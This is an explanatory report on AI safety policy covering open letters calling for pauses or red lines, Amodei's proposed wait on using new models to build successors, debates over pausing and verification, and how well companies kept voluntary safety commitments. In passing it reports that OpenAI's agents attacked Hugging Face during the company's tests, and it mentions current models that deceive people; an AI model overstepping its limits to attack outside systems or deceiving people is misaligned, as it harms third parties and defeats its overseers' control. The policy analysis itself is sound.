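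The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan used to argue that extinction warnings distract from present harms, and now says he was wrong. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes him distinguishing between distracting individuals and distracting the coalitions that influence policy. He thinks neither has happened, and that since President Biden's 2023 executive order, people worried about present harms and people worried about catastrophe have often benefited from each other's efforts despite being generally unwilling to cooperate. Some people from the two groups now campaign together, as with the Pro-Human AI Declaration. The essay claims that, if anything, campaigns about AI ethics have hurt campaigns about safety, because politicians who dislike the ethics campaigns have become hostile to the word "safety". This is an observation about Washington, and the essay has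 no data to test it.

Campaigners who want action on extinction risk may have their own reasons to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) used tests of campaign messages to argue that concern about AI rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health, and that warnings of extinction haven't produced lasting public engagement. Several of them work for communication or policy organisations, so they have an interest in the subject, but their advice would tend to increase attention to present harms.

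Researchers could test the institutional version of the argument by counting hearing hours, grants and news articles before and after prominent warnings such as the extinction statement of May 2023. They would have to compare amounts as well as shares. If a committee spends ten hours on AI's present harms one year, and the next year spends ten on those and six on extinction, the share for present harms falls from 100% to about 63% even though the committee spends as much time on them as before. Distraction would mean that the ten hours fell to seven, or that they would have grown to fifteen without the warnings. The second is much harder to detect and would require a comparison, perhaps with a country where the warnings got little coverage.

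The two causes may compete most directly for funding, since a foundation can't spend the same pound on both legal aid for people misjudged by software and research into controlling frontier AI. But a donor who gives to AI safety to reduce the risk of extinction might otherwise have given to pandemic research, in which case the groups that document present harms have lost no funding.

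## What open letters demand and what a signature shows

Open letters show that many prominent people, including senior staff at AI companies, will publicly call for action on AI, but not how common their views are. People who sign the same letter often disagree about what should happen next. The letters' demands range from more research to an outright ban, so a claim that "thousands of experts want action" means little unless readers know which action the experts want.

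### Seven demands

The table lists the main demands, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Demand | What it would require |
|---|---|
| More research | Governments or universities study the problem, and companies change nothing yet |
| Disclosure | Companies publish their safety practices, known risks and serious incidents |
| Mandatory testing | Companies must have their systems tested, and a regulator can act on the results |
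| Red lines | The law prohibits particular uses or behaviours of AI outright |
| Conditional slowdown | Companies slow down when something agreed in advance happens, such as a worrying test result |
| Moratorium | Companies halt a kind of development for a period or until conditions are met |
| Lasting prohibition | Companies may not build a certain kind of AI, and the ban has no end date |

Some letters make weaker demands. The law firm CMS describes a 2026 statement that mainly asks for research into the economics of AI and for institutions that can adapt quickly. Even companies that supported disclosure now find it somewhat less appealing. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, argues that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient". Two letters from the autumn of 2026 address independent testing. One calls for the conditions for credible testing to be written into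 enforceable standards, according to Pielemeier's *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (2026).

The table's order is approximate because the strength of a demand depends on how much AI it covers as well as how long it lasts. For example, a permanent ban on superintelligence (AI that surpasses humans at nearly every mental task) would let companies keep selling today's chatbots, while a temporary moratorium on the sale of frontier AI could take some of them off the market.

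A red line can also amount to a moratorium. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, distinguishes between prohibited uses of AI, such as mass surveillance, and prohibited behaviours by the system itself, such as helping anyone make a biological weapon. Prohibiting a behaviour restricts how the system is designed, and the article proposes that developers prove before release that their systems will comply. It acknowledges that developers of current language models probably can't. If regulators enforced such a rule strictly, these models would have to stay off the market until someone found a way to prove compliance.

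### Seven letters and what came of them

| Text | Date | Request | Closest demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | March 2023 | Pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Moratorium |
| Extinction statement | May 2023 | Treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority | None |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | September 2025 | Reach an enforceable international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 | Red lines |
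| Superintelligence Statement | October 2025 | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | Lasting prohibition |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration | March 2026 | Keep humans in charge of AI | Several principles, no single demand |
| Pacing the Frontier | July 2026 | Develop the tools needed to slow frontier AI development deliberately | Preparation for a conditional slowdown |
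| Moratorium call | September 2026 | Halt the development, deployment and sale of frontier AI until five conditions are met | Moratorium |

**The 2023 letters.** The Future of Life Institute organised the pause letter, which also called for a government moratorium if companies didn't pause quickly. No leading company paused. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes that the leading researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed it, but Elon Musk was the only head of an AI company to do so. Musk launched a new AI company, xAI, in July 2023.

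Two months after the pause letter, many of the company leaders missing from it signed the extinction statement, organised by the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit. The 22-word statement did not mention a pause. Fortune (2023) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed after criticising the earlier letter for lacking technical detail about where to pause. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Daniela Amodei of Anthropic also signed, but TIME found no signatories from Meta. The statement asked for no particular action, so no one can check whether it was carried out.

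The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* opened in 2025 with more than 200 signatories. According to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*, they included ten Nobel Prize winners and senior employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. CoinGeek says the campaign gave examples of red lines, such as a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, but didn't endorse any specific ones. Governments don't appear to have reached an agreement, and less than four weeks remain before the campaign's deadline. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but it doesn't ban any use of AI.

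The Superintelligence Statement had more than 800 signatories when the Future of Life Institute released it on 22 October 2025, according to The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). The Center for AI Safety later counted over 50,000, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and politicians from the left and right. The letter hasn't led to a worldwide ban, and companies are still trying to build more capable systems.

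**The 2026 letters.** *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has the most varied supporters, and bringing them together may be its main achievement so far. More than 40 organisations endorse it, including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Pause AI.

Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes "Pacing the Frontier", which employees of competing AI companies published on 28 July. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI down, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

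Politicians and company leaders took up the idea within weeks. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), state legislators asked the companies to negotiate a shared pacing framework that outsiders could verify. Amodei called for a slowdown the same month. The employees' letter may have helped, but it appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The attack would probably have increased support for a slowdown even without the letter.

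Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026) gives the text of the 29 September call for a moratorium. Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* reports more than 60 supporters. The supporters want governments to halt frontier AI, companies to stop work on it, and investors to pause funding. The call refers to a growing public consensus on the need for urgent action, though only 30% of Americans in Quinnipiac's September poll chose a halt. No government has imposed the moratorium.

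### What a signature is evidence of

A signature shows that someone was willing to be associated with a text. It doesn't show how widely the text is supported, because signatories choose themselves and organisers rarely publish how many people declined. Fifty thousand signatures could come from most of the people who saw a letter or from a small fraction of them.

The July letter is unusual because one can estimate how many people didn't sign. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, quotes a count comparing the first day's signatures with the number of employees on LinkedIn. By that evening, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed (546 of 5,567), as had 3.3% of OpenAI's (350 of 10,473) and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's (199 of 10,219). The Google figure is probably too high because its signatories include people from other parts of Google, such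 as a security officer at Google Cloud, while the staff total seems to cover only DeepMind.

About 96% of these companies' employees had not signed. Some must have disagreed with the letter, but others may not have seen it, disliked signing petitions, or worked in sales and felt the subject was outside their role. The share who agreed could be anywhere from about 4% to nearly 100%. A random survey of a few hundred employees would estimate that share far better than another thousand signatures would.

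Signatories of the same letter can also want different things. Mowshowitz quotes several of the OpenAI employees who signed in July. Leo Gao believes humanity must coordinate a slowdown to survive. Another, who signed as Vie McCoy, is "not in favor of stopping". Dean Ball doesn't know whether a slowdown will ever be necessary but wants a plan for one. All three could sign because the letter asks only for the tools.

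Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, objects to this vagueness. He suspects that readers will take "emerging risks" to mean incidents like the Hugging Face attack, while many signatories mean the end of humanity. Mowshowitz agrees that the wording is ambiguous but defends it as necessary to get so many important people to sign. He is probably right, but the ambiguity makes the letter weak evidence for any policy more specific than the one it requests.

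Adding up signatures across letters exaggerates support. *MRA Joins Global Call for International Agreement to Check ‘Unprecedented Dangers’* reports that Edetaen Ojo, who directs Media Rights Agenda, signed the red lines call both personally and for the organisation. The organisation then joined the moratorium call, so someone who counted all the names would count Ojo's support three times. This isn't always a serious problem. Pielemeier compared the July letter with three from the autumn of 2026 and found few people on more than one, which he considers a sign that campaigners are poorly coordinated.

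### Did the July signatories go against their employers' interests?

People usually give more weight to a statement that could harm the speaker's own interests. A warning about cigarettes would be more convincing from a tobacco company's chemist than from a rival's lawyer. Supporters of the July letter can make a similar argument, since its signatories earn their living from the technology they want to be able to slow down.

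The argument is weaker than it looks because the largest employers, Anthropic and OpenAI, both endorsed the letter. An Anthropic employee who signed was agreeing with the chief executive. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports Altman saying that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording. The letter also required little of the companies at first, because it called for government support but not for any immediate change in their work.

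In a June 2024 letter, the Spokesman-Review reports, current and former AI company employees accused the companies of having "strong financial incentives" to limit oversight. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI because he no longer believed it would act responsibly. Because the letter criticised employers directly, its signatories had more to lose than those of a letter that did not.

An employer's approval of a letter can make a signature weaker evidence that an employee is worried. Suppose 8% of worried employees would sign a letter their employer disliked, but only 1% of unworried ones. A signature would then multiply the odds that an employee is worried by eight. If the employer's approval raised those figures to 12% and 4%, a signature would multiply the odds by only three.

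The signatures from Google and Meta probably deserve more weight on this point, because Mowshowitz mentions endorsements only from OpenAI and Anthropic. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list saved on the first day, shows 191 signatories from Google and 62 from Meta, together about 22% of the 1,134 names. Nearly a quarter of all signatories were anonymous. Some may have feared consequences at work, though people can want privacy for other reasons.

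Employees who signed may have risked their own money even when their employers approved, because many AI workers own shares whose value depends on rapid growth and could fall in a real slowdown. O'Callahan (2026), a Google engineer who signed, writes in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* that he believes everyone he knows on the list is sincere. He rejects the accusation that they want to hype their products or obtain rules that favour their companies. His testimony covers only the people he knows, but nobody has shown that the signatories as a group were insincere.

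The letter is good evidence that hundreds of people who build frontier AI, including several who run the research, think AI might outpace human control. Their view matters because they can see unreleased systems. The letter is weak evidence that most of their colleagues agree. Their working for AI companies adds less to the letter's credibility than it would if those companies had objected to it.

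### Why companies might slow down together

The signatories' main practical argument is that no company or country wants to slow down alone. Suppose two equally matched companies can each race or spend six extra months on safety. If both take the time, neither loses ground, but if only one does, it loses its customers to the other. Each company is therefore better off racing, whatever the other does, even if both would prefer that neither raced. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and the usual solution is an agreement that both sides can enforce.

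Company leaders have supported a slowdown mostly on the condition that others slow down too. In its endorsement of the July letter, OpenAI wrote that AI development may "at some point in the future" accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it. Altman later said on a podcast that a slower pace might be necessary to give society time to adapt. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Musk both responded favourably when Amodei proposed a slowdown in September. None of these statements commits anyone to a date.

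In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explains why he now favours slowing down, though he thought a pause "made little sense" in 2023. Models were then too weak to deceive people or act independently in any coherent way, so he thought researchers would have learned little from the extra time. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

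Amodei (2026) still opposes a general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, he calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely.

### Amodei's proposal for a 60 to 90 day wait

Amodei's November essay outlines a US law with five elements: risk assessments, independent testing, evaluators placed inside companies, a speed limit on using AI to improve AI, and broader measures to control the pace of frontier AI development. The speed limit, the most original element, would require a company that trains a significantly more capable model to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to make future models more capable. A government agency could extend the wait.

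The rule is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, which then help to build even better ones. Suppose a company finishes a model on 1 March that would double the speed of its research. Under a 90-day wait, its researchers would have to rely on older models until 30 May. They would complete 90 days of work at the old speed, which they could have done in 45 days with the new model, so the wait would cost them 45 days. In general, the delay is

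w × (1 − 1/s),

where w is the length of the wait and s is how many times faster the new model makes research. If the model made research only 10% faster, a 90-day wait would cost about eight days. The rule would therefore have little effect on modest improvements and more on the ones Amodei considers dangerous.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) uses a computer model of AI progress to estimate the total effect. He works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development and favours a pause. The table shows his median estimates, which are very uncertain and assume that the waits apply to every improvement.

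| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Both delays from the longer waiting period are much shorter than the extra year or two Amodei hopes for. His fifth element could add more time, because it would let the government block models whose safeguards had not kept up with their abilities. But the benefit would then depend much more on how strictly officials used that power than on the waiting period, which is the part that attracted attention.

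Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and the model's alignment. Amodei calls this delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Lifland's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because the company's other research continues, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

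### The case for a full pause

Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try to negotiate a slowdown with China. He thinks making advanced AI safe will take many years, much longer than the American lead will last. A pause would also show China that the United States was serious. If the talks failed, he would resume development as slowly as the competition allowed.

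Soares makes a simpler argument. Experts disagree about whether AI has a 2% to 20% chance of destroying civilisation or a chance above 90%, and officials would immediately close a bridge if engineers gave those odds of its collapse. The comparison is a good answer to anyone who wants certainty before acting. It is less helpful on whether a pause would work, because closing a bridge keeps everyone off it, while a pause in one country leaves others free to continue. A pause could also delay cures for people like Amodei's father, who died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

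The two sides disagree mainly about how long safety research will take and whether China would cooperate. People who expect a solution within two years can reasonably prefer a short domestic slowdown, but those who expect it to take ten years have to rely on an international agreement, however hard that is to get.

### When a pause would start and end

The 2023 pause letter called for an immediate halt of at least six months. An alternative is to pause only when tests find something dangerous. *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper on this approach, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that companies should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The sample was small, and the experts may have had different thresholds in mind for "sufficiently dangerous". A conditional pause causes little disruption if the danger never appears, but it depends on tests that can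 detect the danger in time.

How a pause would end can matter more than how it would start. The September 2026 moratorium would last until governments had set up independent certification, safety disclosure, liability for companies and executives, bans on uncontrollable capabilities, and strict controls in critical sectors. Governments could meet most of these conditions by passing laws, but certification must also include effective ways to contain AI and shut it down, which may require scientific advances. The Superintelligence Statement's conditions are harder to judge because it doesn't specify what share of scientists makes a "broad" consensus or how to measure "strong public buy-in". Opponents of lifting the ban could always argue that the conditions hadn't been met.

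### How outsiders could check

A company could announce a pause and keep working in secret, so rivals would want proof. Amodei proposes giving outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic has begun doing this voluntarily. Evaluators could inspect training runs and see which models researchers were using. Companies also may not always know what their own models are doing. According to Nolan, Hugging Face had detected and contained the July attack days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests.

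Agreements between companies also raise a legal problem, because competition law restricts deals among rivals to limit output. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination would therefore need government support.

Checking another country is harder. O'Callahan argues that outsiders would notice if China's leading companies changed course, because those companies currently publish their models for anyone to download. But if they stopped publishing, they could have either stopped development or continued it in secret. Inspectors would still have to visit data centres or measure how much computing power they used. Nolan reports that some experts want a deal like those on nuclear weapons, with verification and limits on both sides.

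### Who would gain

Karpf doubts that Amodei should set the terms of a slowdown. When Amodei called for one, Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and a uniform slowdown would help it stay ahead. In *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), the digital rights group Fight for the Future similarly distrusts the motives of company leaders generally, but it believes their warnings and wants strict regulation that they don't control.

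The waiting period doesn't clearly favour the leading company. It would apply to models with significantly greater capabilities, so the leader might have to wait while a rival a few months behind caught up. Investors didn't seem alarmed. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the November essay. Investors may have thought the delays would cost little, or that a reputation for caution outweighed a six-week delay.

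If only the United States paused, Chinese companies would gain time to catch up. If both countries paused, the benefit to everyone else would depend on how researchers and companies used the time. A year-long pause could help a great deal if researchers learned to detect deception in AI systems, but it might make the next stage of the race faster and more dangerous if companies stockpiled chips for the restart.

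## How far companies have kept their voluntary commitments

AI companies have kept many of their easier promises about safety. They have published policies, joined bodies that share information about risks, and let outsiders test some of their models. Outsiders can't confirm whether companies have kept many of their other promises. Several leading companies have also weakened their hardest promise, which was to stop work on a model if they couldn't make it safe. Supporters of binding rules cite this record as evidence that voluntary commitments are not enough.

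### Three kinds of promise

A company can make a promise to a government, sign a code with other companies, or write its own safety framework, which sets out the dangers it tests for and how it will respond to them.

| Kind of promise | Examples | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Promise to a government | White House commitments (2023), Frontier AI Safety Commitments made at the Seoul summit (2024) | Not doing what the company told the government it would do |
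| Code that companies may sign | EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, AI Elections Accord | Signing the code and then ignoring one of its measures |
| Company's own safety framework | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Training or releasing a model without the safeguards that the current policy requires |

A company can't break a code it never signed, however careless it is. Companies sign the EU code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, so a signatory that ignores the code may also be breaking the law.

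Safety frameworks have a different weakness, because the company that wrote the policy can rewrite it. A company about to exceed one of its own limits can raise the limit first. It would not technically have broken its commitment, but people who relied on the original limit would have lost its protection.

### Scoring the White House commitments

Sixteen companies made the White House commitments: seven in July 2023, eight that September, and Apple in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked all sixteen against public evidence. They worked in four steps:

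1. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each based on a passage from the original text. The commitment to secure model weights, for example, became three indicators, one of which was whether the company had a programme to detect threats from insiders.
2. They collected documents that each company had published by the end of 2024, using an AI search tool to find more. They ignored leaks and press reports.
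3. Two members of the team separately gave each company a 1 or a 0 on every indicator, a total of 480 decisions each. A company got a 1 only if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described.
4. The whole team discussed every disagreement and settled on a final score.

The average score was 52%, and scores ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. (Wang and colleagues give 54% in the summary of a shorter version. The individual scores add up to 256 points out of 480, or 53.3%.) The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. Apple's score was low partly because it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

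The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, or 75.6%. Two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time, because the team awarded about half of the available points. The scorers' agreement was therefore roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues attribute the disagreements mainly to the vague wording of the commitments. For example, companies promised to work on "advancing privacy" without specifying what would count as an advance.

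Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, the numerical settings that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. One of the 11 was Palantir, which doesn't seem to develop frontier models and so may have few weights to protect. In their detailed results, Wang and colleagues instead give Palantir full marks by default, which raises the average to 23% and leaves ten companies at zero.

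### One company's score

Anthropic received 24 of the 30 points.

| Commitment | Points | Why Anthropic lost points or got them by default |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming (testers try to make the system misbehave) | 3 of 3 | |
| Sharing information about risks | 4 of 4 | |
| Securing model weights | 2 of 3 | Didn't specify that only staff who need the weights can access them |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 of 2 | |
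| Marking AI-made audio and images | 4 of 4 | Made no audio or images, so got all four points by default |
| Public reporting | 7 of 7 | |
| Research on risks to society | 2 of 4 | No evidence found on privacy or on giving its trust and safety team enough power |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 0 of 3 | Courses on using its chatbot weren't aimed at students or workers in general, and no evidence found of support for research on problems such as climate change |

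Its score was 80% (24 ÷ 30). Without the four default points, it would have been 77% (20 ÷ 26). The default points matter more for lower-scoring companies. Cohere, a Canadian developer, would fall from 43% to 35% without them.

OpenAI scored one point more than Anthropic. Like every other company, OpenAI got no point for helping citizens to understand AI, although it and Microsoft had set up a $2 million fund for AI education among voters and vulnerable communities. Wang and colleagues gave no credit for the fund because the companies described it as teaching people what AI can do, and didn't mention AI's limitations or effects. The team was more generous to Meta, which got a point for protecting children because it worked with child safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms makes child exploitation harder to detect. The scores depend so much on such judgements that a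 difference of one or two points between companies means very little.

### Missing evidence or missing action?

The main objection to these scores is that a company may have kept a promise without publishing proof. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to tell the public anything, and it accounts for seven of the 30 indicators. On the other 23, a zero means Wang and colleagues found no adequate evidence. Salesforce, for example, reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but got no point for them because it hadn't disclosed whether they covered misuse, societal risks and national security.

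Secrecy can also be sensible, because a company that described its defences in full would help people trying to steal its model. Wang and colleagues accept this but argue that companies made these promises publicly, often claim to support transparency, and could disclose more without harming themselves. At least one company earned a point on each of the three security indicators, so some disclosure is possible. Anthropic, for example, disclosed that it had an insider-threat programme.

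The 17% measures how much outsiders can confirm, so it is a good argument for more disclosure, but it doesn't show that the companies that scored zero have poor security.

The objection doesn't apply to public reporting, because there companies promised to publish. The average score on that commitment was 64%. Some of the missing points probably reflect broken promises. Others may reflect documents that the team's search missed, or models that the commitments didn't cover. The companies that signed in July 2023 had limited their promises to models more powerful than any then available, and those that joined in September had limited theirs to models more powerful than their own best.

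Some scores may also be too high, because Wang and colleagues took the companies' documents at face value. The scores cannot show whether the promises changed anything, since a company that red-teamed its models in 2024 might have done so anyway. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report on each commitment within about six months of making it and explain what they changed.

### The election pledges

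In February 2024, 27 technology companies signed the AI Elections Accord at a security conference in Munich. They made eight pledges on deceptive AI-made election content, including pledges to detect it, respond to it and teach the public about it. PBS's *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* suggested at the time that vague wording and the lack of binding requirements had probably helped attract so many companies.

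The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, checked the results a year later in *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). Companies had three opportunities to report their progress: a letter from Senator Mark Warner, an update for the accord's website, and a request from the Brennan Center. About 85% gave the senator some information, but fewer than half used either of the other opportunities. The companies addressed an average of 66% of the eight pledges.

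The Brennan Center rated each pledge as met, partly met, or "not met or no information provided". That last category combines companies that did nothing with companies that didn't reply. The centre's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) reports that 65.5% of these ratings were given because companies never submitted reports. Some may have run out of time. The centre wrote to Amazon on 18 December asking for a statement before 16 January, which gave the company about four weeks, including the holidays (Brennan Center, 2025).

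Ratings also depended on how much detail a company gave. Google told Senator Warner about €25 million for media literacy and election information panels on several of its services, and the centre rated its pledge on public education as met. In its update for the accord's website, Google mentioned only general support for media literacy, and the centre rated the same pledge as partly met. To reduce this effect, the centre used each company's best rating from the three reports in its final comparison.

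The Brennan Center accepted all the companies' claims as true because the accord gave outsiders no way to audit them. Its check is therefore good evidence that many companies failed to report what they did to keep their promises, but much weaker evidence that they broke those promises. However, the accord included a pledge of transparency to the public, and a company that never reported on its work is very unlikely to have kept that pledge.

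### How the AI Safety Index grades companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies, including three from China and one from Europe. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, and the institute published the results in July. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, and three companies got an F.

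| Company | Average score | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C− | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

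"Existential safety" means a company's preparation for extreme risks from future systems, including loss of control.

Each reviewer gives a company a letter grade for each area, and the institute converts the letters to numbers: 4 for an A, 3 for a B, 2 for a C, 1 for a D and 0 for an F. A plus or minus adds or subtracts about a third of a point. The company's score for an area is the average of its reviewers' grades, so grades of B, B−, C+ and C would give it 2.5 ((3.0 + 2.7 + 2.3 + 2.0) ÷ 4). The institute then averages the scores for the six areas, weighting them equally.

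The published grades suggest that the institute rounds scores down, so the numerical scores are more informative than the letters. Anthropic scored 2.66 and received a C+ (2.3), although it was only 0.04 points short of a B− (2.7). xAI missed a D− by 0.05 points.

### How far to trust the grades

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for strict rules. It organised the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 Superintelligence Statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence. One of the index's 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed that statement, and another is whether it completed the institute's survey.

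Both indicators are among the ten in their area. If reviewers weighted all ten equally, endorsing the statement could change a company's overall score by at most 0.07 points (4.3 ÷ 60, where 4.3 is the value of an A+). That is small, but more than the 0.04 points by which Anthropic missed a B−. The real effect is unknown because reviewers choose their own weights and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. The indicator is hard to justify anyway, since a company could take great care with its models and still oppose a ban.

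The choice of reviewers probably matters more. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that several of them share serious concerns about advanced AI. One, David Krueger, initiated the 2023 statement on extinction. Reviewers sceptical of such concerns might have given every company higher marks, particularly for existential safety. The ranking is more trustworthy than the grades, because harsh marking lowers every company's grade but need not change their order. Wang and colleagues used a different method and older evidence, and also put OpenAI and Anthropic first, followed by Google and then Meta.

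Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises companies that let anyone download their models, because their customers can add the safety controls they need. This may explain some of its low marks, but not why it has no published safety framework.

The Future of Life Institute reports that DeepSeek, Mistral, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no published framework for severe risks. Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu) were among the 16 companies that pledged in Seoul in May 2024 to develop such frameworks and to be open with outsiders about them. Two years later, neither had published one, which is among the clearest cases of companies not keeping a voluntary commitment. Even if they have internal policies, they haven't kept the pledge to be open about them. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud didn't make the Seoul commitments, so they broke no promise made there.

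### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, was the first framework of its kind from any company. Anthropic (2026) describes the original policy as a set of if-then commitments. For example, if a model became capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon, the company would have to introduce stronger safeguards against misuse and theft. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic promised to pause development and release if it couldn't introduce the required safeguards in time, though the exceptions to this promise changed over the years.

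| Version of the policy | What Anthropic would do without the required safeguards |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Pause, except in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | Pause, unless a competitor had passed the same danger threshold, or soon would, without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | No general promise to pause; publish a report on the risks and the reasons for continuing |

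Anthropic put the exception for competitors in a footnote, where it was easy to miss. In the summary of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund write that many people took the promise to be binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

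**The company's reasons.** Anthropic had expected tests to show when a model became dangerous, but the results were often ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but this didn't prove that the risk was high either. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were unclear, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

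A single company may also be unable to provide some of the safeguards for more advanced models. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which considers protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies. Anthropic had hoped governments would step in by this stage, but they had moved slowly.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. Williams and Freund also describe the argument that the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it would lead to expensive safeguards or a pause.

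One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Other critics complain that the company had presented its promise as firmer than it was. Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use its decision as an excuse. They also think a company that considers the problem too big to solve alone should campaign harder for regulation.

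On balance, though, Williams and Freund support the change. If Anthropic had kept the promise, it would have had to either pause and fall behind or use the exception for competitors, which would have given it a reason to play down the additional danger from its own models. They think it is more honest to drop a promise that the company wouldn't keep in practice.

This defence assumes that Anthropic probably wouldn't have paused, which Williams and Freund already believed. But even a promise with a one-in-five chance of being kept gives the public some protection, and breaking it is embarrassing. As Williams and Freund acknowledge, a company that reports an unacceptable risk and justifies a release anyway won't face the same outcry as one that breaks a promise to pause.

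Anthropic changed the policy openly and before its models reached the levels that would have required the strictest safeguards, so it didn't break its promise in the narrow sense. But the episode is evidence that a company can withdraw a voluntary promise when keeping it starts to look burdensome.

### What replaced the promise

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic has promised to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. Stronger security designed to stop governments from stealing its models is now only a recommendation for the industry. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and could relax them if competitors did less. Now it starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead.

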